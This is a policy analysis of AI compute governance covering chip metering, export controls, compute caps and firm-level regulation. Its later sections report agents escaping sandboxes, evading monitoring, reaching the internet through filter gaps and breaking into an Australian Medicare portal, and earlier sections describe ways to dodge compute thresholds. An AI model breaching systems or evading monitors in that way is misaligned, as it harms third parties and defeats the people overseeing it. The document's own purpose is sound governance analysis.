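The arithmetic of a cap would be simple. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days. A firm with 1,000 such chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24, and a regulator could halve that by licensing 1.3 × 10^24 every 30 days. The firm could divide its allowance among any number of models and instances. The regulator couldn't tell from the meter whether the firm had used it for curing diseases or breaking into networks.

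Other designs differ mainly in where they put the meter. One puts a "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. This is easier to protect but would fail completely if someone broke into the case. The cheapest design uses performance counters already in the H100. Engineers built these to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. RAND, a research institute, describes a milder licence under which an unlicensed chip keeps 1% of its performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

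*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. These are its ratings for mechanisms that attach to chips or the factories that make them:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Deployable | Buyers in third countries resell the chips |
| Inspections | Deployable | They take many people and can't be continuous |
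| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | AI looks much like other heavy computing |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Deployable; near-term for full production controls | They work only while few countries make the equipment |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure identifiers need more research |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware | Someone might build equipment to fake replies |
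| On-chip metering | Research needed | Nobody has a working prototype |
| Off-switches and hardware licences | Research needed | New chips take years to replace old ones |
| Remote disabling | Research needed; politically speculative | Few states would accept a foreign off-switch |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size | Training needs less and less communication |
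| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | Nobody has designed the handling of keys |

The mechanisms that can already be used mostly control sales or detect large sites. Mechanisms that would cap computing need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years before enough chips carry them. If chip makers began in January 2027, a metering system would reach a large share of chips sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

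### Old chips, Chinese chips and rented chips

Millions of advanced chips are already in use without meters, and a new law can't add circuits to them. Supporters can reply that a software update could add location checks, the first step, to chips such as the H100. But an owner who has smuggled a chip has no reason to install the update. Chips do get old, though, so if governments soon began requiring meters on new ones, the unmetered chips would make up a smaller part of the world's computing each year.

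China is also making its own chips, but experts disagree about how good they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is "generations behind" in key areas, and another that domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. China has also used foreign parts. The Republican chairman of the House's China committee stated in a letter that Huawei obtained millions of parts for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a front company in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that foundries must now presume that such chips are restricted unless an exemption applies.

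Supporters of the Match Act want to control chipmaking machines as well as chips. Dutch and Japanese companies may still service equipment in Chinese factories, which American companies can't do. The act would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to match American rules, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Going this far could backfire. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, very strict controls can speed up a rival's own chip industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

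Renting chips in data centres abroad was the easiest way for Chinese companies to get round US export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules didn't expressly forbid this, though BIS now maintains that they have forbidden it since 2023. The November rule requires a licence for chips sent to any data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch gave the same figure.

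A Chinese laboratory with 750 H100s would need about five months to match the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3. It might do better by splitting its chips among data centres, because the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A laboratory that rented 740 chips in each of ten unconnected centres would have 7,400 without exceeding the limit at any of them. Training one model across all ten would probably require linking them, but running separate instances wouldn't. A cap on each agent has the same weakness. Closing the gap would require data centres to pool their customer records.

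### More work from each chip

A limit on chips also weakens as software improves. If the computing needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, as in the earlier example, 1,000 chips can do after three years what 27,000 would have done at the start. A government that limits a rival to 1,000 chips would have to cut the limit to 37 by then to hold the rival at its original level of ability.

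Supporters of export controls are right that the controls can help a country stay ahead as everyone's software improves, because a country with a hundred times as many chips still has a hundred times as much computing. But the controls can only delay a rival's progress toward a particular dangerous ability, because better software eventually lets the rival reach it with fewer chips.

Better software also makes large training runs harder to detect. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. This is a serious problem for inspectors who look for large buildings with high power use. It matters less for a registry or a meter, because a given number of chips has the same total capacity wherever they are.

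### Who pays for the controls

Most buyers of advanced chips aren't smuggling anything. A Malaysian bank that wants its own AI servers now needs an American licence, and any Chinese ownership in its structure may prompt more questions. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so those without earlier approval face immediate disruption in getting advanced chips made.

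Privacy and sovereignty are larger concerns for controls that don't exist yet. A registry would show a government who owns which computers, and an off-switch would let it disable computers in another country's hospitals or universities. Extending the controls to smaller systems to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

Supporters can answer part of this. Consumer laptops aren't the target, and the November rule's restriction on data centres exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it computes. Some designs would require a majority of governments to approve disabling a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that governments don't need tamper-proof chips. For companies and criminals, cheating only has to cost more than complying,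 while for a state it has to leave traces that inspectors can find.

The burden falls mostly on foreign buyers, while the largest American companies face neither the burden nor the limit. An American laboratory can buy as many chips as it can pay for and run as many instances as those chips can hold. A law requiring a meter in chips sold in the United States could change that, but the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips.

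## Capping what data centres may compute

Export controls determine who may hold advanced chips, but permitted buyers can use them as much as they like and for any purpose. Some researchers want an international treaty to limit the amount of computing. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. Others have since suggested specific limits, though no government has signed such a treaty.

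### The proposed ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would set much higher caps.

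| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for later fine-tuning and similar work) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
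| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The bans are caps, and the lower figures are triggers for a licence or for monitoring.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s allows about 10,000 chips and one of 10^20 allows about 100,000. The lower thresholds of 10^17 and 10^18 correspond to about 100 and 1,000 chips. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a ceiling of 10^19 could mean 10,000 chips or 5,000, depending on which speed the treaty uses. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by also stating their limit as speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits.

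A limit on speed also sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size. A cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s could reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

The training ban in MIRI's proposed treaty would cover models that are already well behind the leaders. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. It chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report its code, its data and its estimate of the computing required. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and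 an international technical body could pause it.

### Counting agents from chips

A ceiling on training compute doesn't limit how many copies of a trained model can run, and inference already accounts for much of the compute used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training, and recommends that regulators count both.

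Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would let data centres keep running any number of instances of existing models. They focus on training because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They admit that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control both training and inference.

Every running instance needs chip time, whichever account or company started it. A limit on inference compute is therefore the closest thing to a cap on the number of copies. The number of agents that a data centre can run at once is:

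agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

The 10,000 chips that *A Narrow Path* would allow could run an estimated 200,000 agents. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token. An H100 could write 5,000 tokens a second at its rated speed, but real chips write far fewer. If each chip reaches 10% of the rated speed, or 500 tokens a second, and each agent writes 25 tokens a second, one chip can run 20 agents.

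The chip speed is Nvidia's, but the model size, the 10% and the agent's pace are assumptions, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A smaller model changes it a great deal. If the developer distils the model into one that uses 20 billion parameters per token, each chip can run 100 agents instead of 20:

| Limit | Chips | Agents, larger model | Agents, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
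| 16 H100s | 16 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2 million | 10 million |

The data centre in the fourth row gains 800,000 agents without adding a chip or breaking the rule. A regulator would have to cut the ceiling to a fifth of its original level to keep the number of agents at 200,000, and cut it again after each similar improvement.

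Large groups of agents can also run below these thresholds. At 20 agents per chip, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have needed 35 chips. OpenAI's models may well need ten times as much computing per token as the larger model in the table, in which case the attack would have needed 350 chips. That is still below the level of about 1,000 chips at which *Keep the Future Human* would start to regulate computing speed.

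The number of agents also depends on how fast each one works. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second instead of 25, the 10,000 chips run only 50,000 agents, but each agent does four times as much. If agents spend half their time waiting for websites to load, the same chips can serve about twice as many. The chips produce at most 5 million tokens a second in every case, so the ceiling limits total work more reliably than the number of agents. A drafter who also wants to limit the number of agents, perhaps because each one can hold an account or cast a vote, needs a separate limit.

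With a ceiling on a data centre's total computing speed, inspectors also don't need to work out whether its chips are training models or running them. If the ceiling covered only one of these uses, an operator could evade it by claiming the chips were doing the other.

### How anyone would check

Cloud companies already keep much of the information a regulator would need. Their billing records show which chips each customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring through these records as deployable now. The main weakness of this monitoring is that each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover developers that use their own chips.

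The September 2026 taxonomy *Beyond Training* gives the same rating to token counting, account identification, rate limits and switching off a running deployment. All four are in commercial use, but the rating means only that a product exists. *Beyond Training* found no mechanism that would be adequate against a state running its own data centres, and it didn't rate models that people run on their own computers.

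*Identity checks* would require a cloud provider to go beyond ordinary account sign-up and establish who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these checks as near-term, because a single provider could do them easily but providers have no system for combining their records. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them.

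The 2023 US executive order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Export law still gives some companies a reason to check. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad needs a licence for its chips if it supplies Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing, so it has to know which customers are Chinese. Providers also have their own policies. Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so an investigator who asked about a customer after two months might find those logs gone.

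*Inspection* is the most popular check, and seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could hold a known data centre to its limit with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work. If that failed, inspectors could cut the power. This approach would work for a low limit as well as a high one.

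Finding undeclared data centres is harder, especially if they are small. Power monitoring can help find large ones, since 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. Electricity records would only narrow the search, though, because bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power day and night.

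A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of businesses. Enforcing the 10^17 line in *A Narrow Path* would therefore depend on sites declaring themselves, though inspectors could probably find sites large enough to reach its 10^19 ceiling.

*Workload classification* is the attempt to infer from the outside what chips are doing. Training usually shows up as steady, heavy use of the chips and constant traffic between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one set of tests in which software used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and rates the method as ready for use with cloud providers that cooperate.

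Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs can be false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 95 of the training runs but also flags 495 other jobs, so only about one flagged job in six is training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when a developer disguises the job.

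Reinforcement learning makes training easier to disguise, because generating the answers that the model learns from is inference. A developer could generate them on chips declared for serving customers and send them to a hidden site for training. *Beyond Training* discusses a different kind of classification, which judges what sort of work a model is doing by recording which of its parts respond to each request. It rates this method as near-term, though none of the main providers offers it, and rates measuring the energy used by each request as speculative.

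*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that inspectors recompute a model's outputs to check that the developer isn't hiding other data in them. It guesses that these checks would take about a year to put in place, and that developers would need at least another year to get round them.

### Splitting the work

An operator can split inference between sites with almost no loss, because instances working on separate tasks don't need to communicate. Five data centres of 10,000 chips each could together run a million of the larger agents in the example, with every site within the limit. If all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were as fast as an H100, their owners could comply with a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s per site by spreading them across about 2,000 sites. The ceiling limits an operator's total computing power only if someone adds up all of that operator's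 sites.

Training is harder to split between sites, because the chips have to keep combining their results. In ordinary training they exchange data at each step, over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then compress the changes and average them with those from the other sites. In principle, these methods can work over an ordinary home internet connection.

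Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that uses this method to hide from the treaty. Every site stays at or below the computing speed of 16 H100s, so an inspector who found one might take it for a separate cluster too small to need registering. The developer has about two years. These were the cheapest arrangements that crossed three of the lines in laws and proposals:

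| Training total | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Well-planned run at one site that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Rahman concludes that a determined developer could get past every existing or proposed threshold. This is convincing for the lower two thresholds, since many companies could easily afford $31 million, but much less so at 10^26 FLOP. Small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a small model for far longer than is efficient. A developer that spent $3.8 billion would get a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

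The figures also extrapolate well beyond published results. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the lowest total in the table. Rahman took the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, while the largest simulated run has thousands. He also assumes the developer never runs out of good training text. But the methods are improving, and he usually assumed they would work less well at larger scale.

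Splitting a training run across data centres doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The EU and California count a model's total training compute wherever the chips are, and the treaty treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. A developer who splits a run to avoid the rules is relying on nobody finding out, which makes little sense for a company that plans to sell the model openly. A government or criminal group that wants to keep the model for itself has more to gain from splitting a run.

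The simulation led MIRI to change the treaty's registration rule. The original rule measured only speed, so a developer could avoid registering by using older chips with plenty of memory. Fifty Nvidia A100s are slightly slower together than 16 H100s but hold 4,000 gigabytes, about three times as much. The new rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, which would allow only 16 A100s at an unregistered site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

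MIRI expects whistleblowers to expose such a project, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This is a good argument about the largest runs, but a run of 10^25 FLOP needed only 34 sites under the old rule, and a small, loyal crew could look after even five times as many (170). Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would also fail, since each site would use less than 40 megabits a second and could disguise its traffic as ordinary use. He has more confidence in tracking the chips, because a split run needs more of them.

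Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term *compute structuring* for splitting work to avoid thresholds. One way to do this is to use several cloud companies. In one scheme described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. At 35% of an H100's rated speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours. If the warning comes at a quarter of that, or 2 million, a customer who divides the work evenly among five providers uses 1.6 million at each and triggers no warning. Pooling the providers' records would reveal the total, unless the customer had opened the accounts through separate front companies.

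Personal computers are the hardest case for a cap. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the treaty's limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers and does not affect households today. But Scher and colleagues also cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 H100s, or two to six home computers, after three years to keep covering the same ability.

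They think monitoring people's home computers would be wrong as well as difficult, so they propose restricting research on more efficient training instead. A cap on computing alone probably wouldn't stop that research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined which past improvements researchers could have developed under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. The research restrictions would affect perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, some of whom have no interest in building superintelligence.

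### Privacy, trade secrets and rationing

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether checks are technically possible. Many of the people and companies affected would object on other grounds.

*Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. A request might contain a medical question or a draft contract. Supporters can reply that inspectors could enforce a limit on a data centre's total speed without reading requests, by counting the chips and confirming how fast they can run.

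*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an even less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

Companies have more to fear from rules on training, because the treaty would let inspectors from a rival country see their code and data. MIRI suggests that inspectors could examine the data in person at the developer's secure site, under supervision, so that no copies leave the building. An inspector could still remember a clever training method. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty risks leaking sensitive information.

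They also accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few monitored sites and tracks researchers. But they argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. That argument should persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would gain very little from accepting the surveillance now.

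A ceiling on inference would also force customers to compete for limited capacity. Once a data centre reaches its limit, a hospital's request to read scans has to wait behind a company's request for ad copy, or the operator raises prices until one of them drops out. A regulator could exempt medical work, but it would then have to check which requests were medical. Counting chips avoids that intrusion only if the limit treats every use alike.

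## Putting the limit on the firm

If limits apply to agents, models or data centres, someone still has to add up how much one operator controls. A limit on the firm applies to that total directly. A firm also has an address, a bank account and officers who can be held responsible.

### The case for covering developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Besides the problems with training compute, they cite the different ways American regulators treat drug makers and banks. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, since a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise many financial companies as a whole, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer resembles a bank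 more than a drug maker, since the safety of a widely used model depends on how the company guards it, monitors it and responds to new attacks.

Rules on how AI is used would cover far more people. Texas legislators considered a bill in early 2025 that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer might have had to write one to post a job advert on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

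Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research aims at models that learn from large, varied data and can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an example, and lawmakers could choose another, count only spending on computing, or combine several conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

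Anthropic's accounts, published when it filed to go public in October 2026, show why it matters whether a trigger counts spending or revenue. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), the company had $386 million in revenue and a $2.98 billion operating loss in 2024, so it must have spent about $3.4 billion. If California's SB 53 had applied in 2025, its threshold of $500 million in revenue the previous year would have put Anthropic in the lower tier, although it was already one of the leading developers. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would have covered the company, as long as research made up at least 30% of its costs.

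Spending is hard to measure, though. Published accounts usually don't separate AI research from other research, and a company with many businesses could book the engineers who improve its models under its cloud or advertising division. If the trigger counted only computing costs, companies would find it harder to understate their spending, because chip purchases and cloud contracts leave invoices.

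### One total for every copy

A limit on the firm passes the copying test because it applies to all of the firm's models, instances and internal uses together. A developer that starts another million instances, fine-tunes ten new versions of a model or spreads its work over twenty data centres is still subject to the same limit.

A limit on the firm also does better on the coordination test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that runs dozens or hundreds of small models as one system, each trained with too little computing power for any rule on models to apply. In another of their examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that does. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. A third developer might keep its best model unreleased and use it to trade on financial markets.

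Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. A rule about models wouldn't apply to any of these.

Covering the firm also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions between those regular reports. They warn against covering only developers whose models have already shown dangerous properties, because that would give developers a reason not to look for such properties.

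### Triggers that combine a model test with a money test

Recent proposals mostly combine the two approaches. Anthropic's June framework pairs a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pairs 10^26 FLOP with $100 million in training spending over the past year.

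Three invented developers show how much the choice matters:

| Developer | $1 billion research trigger | Anthropic's trigger | ARI's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent $300 million on AI research, all of it on training; earned $40 million; largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Spent $2 billion on AI research; largest model 8 × 10^24 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
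| Spent $600 million on AI research; earned $3 billion from AI; largest model 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Requiring a company to meet both tests exempts small companies and large ones that build only modest models. But someone still has to count the operations used in training, so the disputes over training compute return. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a compromise in which training one large model brings a company under the law, and the company's duties then cover everything it does.

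Anthropic's framework partly does this. A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months covering all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also name an officer responsible for its safety framework and certify each year that it had followed the framework. ARI would have developers report every quarter how much of their computing goes to AI research that runs without human direction. Only a rule on the firm can require that figure, because the research may involve many models.

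### OpenAI's pauses

Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 showed how a firm behaves when it has to act itself. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July.

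A single decision covered several models and every stage of their use. An outside regulator would have struggled to impose the same limit through chips, because it would have needed to know which machines were running the affected models that day, information OpenAI already had.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate despite barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses, and it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

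The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

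OpenAI therefore chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, with no outside confirmation that the repairs worked. The pause shows that a large developer can halt its most capable systems quickly, which matters for any law that might order such a halt. It is weaker evidence that developers will halt voluntarily when the pause would last more than 11 days.

### The Medicare breach

The other episode began with an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case on 23 November, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence:

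- **19 June (Australian time):** The agent breaches the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
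- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability.
- **Nine days after the email:** The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials have heard about it.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government, 29 of them after its own staff had recorded the breach. It said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting, but had since learned that it is better to report with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar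 incidents.

The hearing is the best argument for putting the limit on the firm. The inquiry could ask Kwon why the warning took so long and what OpenAI would change, and it could not have asked an agent or a file of weights. But OpenAI could choose whom to send, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

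Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed. A duty to report such incidents therefore depends heavily on the firm reporting itself, and the existing drafts differ on whether OpenAI would have had to. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would arguably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, or by about 15 August. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it probably would not have covered this case. Under both, the report would go to the American government, and Australia would still have had to wait for someone to pass it on.

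The Australian government is considering its own mandatory reporting rules for AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. In October the government was also examining whether the hack had broken Australian law. The case has strengthened the governing Labor party's argument for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### Fines against revenue

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

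Anthropic is the best test case because it has published its accounts, while OpenAI has filed only confidentially for its own share sale, as Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* notes. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, or the equivalent of California's maximum fine every eight minutes.

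The EU's maximum depends on which revenue figure applies:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Audit required for a US share filing? | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | Yes | $138 million |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | No | $1.0 billion |
| Run rate at 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | No | $2.4 billion |

American rules require such a filing to include audited accounts for full years, but companies normally leave the quarters since then unaudited, so the 2026 figures should be read as unaudited. The run rate is the least useful of the three because it only projects recent business over a whole year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) warns that it isn't the same as reported annual revenue.

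A fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover, so the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million this year, or 18 hours of its third-quarter revenue. Growth slowed in that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will reach about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the same amount.

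Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue could release a model a week earlier by skipping a required assessment, and the new model added 1% to sales. The extra week would bring in about $13 million, which is 13 times California's maximum penalty for one violation but less than a hundredth of the EU's maximum in 2027. If the developer expects to escape punishment most of the time, California's expected penalty is even smaller relative to the gain.

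Reviewing past incidents can also cost more than the fine. In October OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for further misbehaviour by its agents. Two days of that spending exceeds the most California could fine it for a single violation, so a company that weighed only those two costs would have no financial reason to search.

Under Anthropic's framework, penalties would increase with global annual revenue and repeated violations, which fixes the main fault in California's law. Even so, a $1.5 billion fine would equal little more than 1% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. For the largest developers, an order to stop selling a model is probably a bigger threat than any of these fines.

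### Splitting the company

A developer could try to escape a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this tactic. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that exists only to shield them, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of companies that operate as one business. Labour law treats closely linked companies as a single employer, and banking law has tests for who controls a company. So few companies work at the frontier that a sudden set of new affiliates would be obvious.

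This is a good reply for companies under common control. To evade such a rule, a developer would have to hand its staff, chips and weights to a company it didn't actually control. It would give up far more than the $500 that a false controller was assumed to cost in the earlier spending-cap example.

Partnerships are harder to cover with a rule based on control. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and both supply it with computing power. These are minority stakes, so such a rule would count the three companies separately even if they planned a project together. New York's RAISE Act handles this better because it also covers groups that act in concert. Ball and Ramakrishnan also refer to "related entities acting in concert", but their sample text mentions only "an individual or entity".

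### Small, foreign and missing developers

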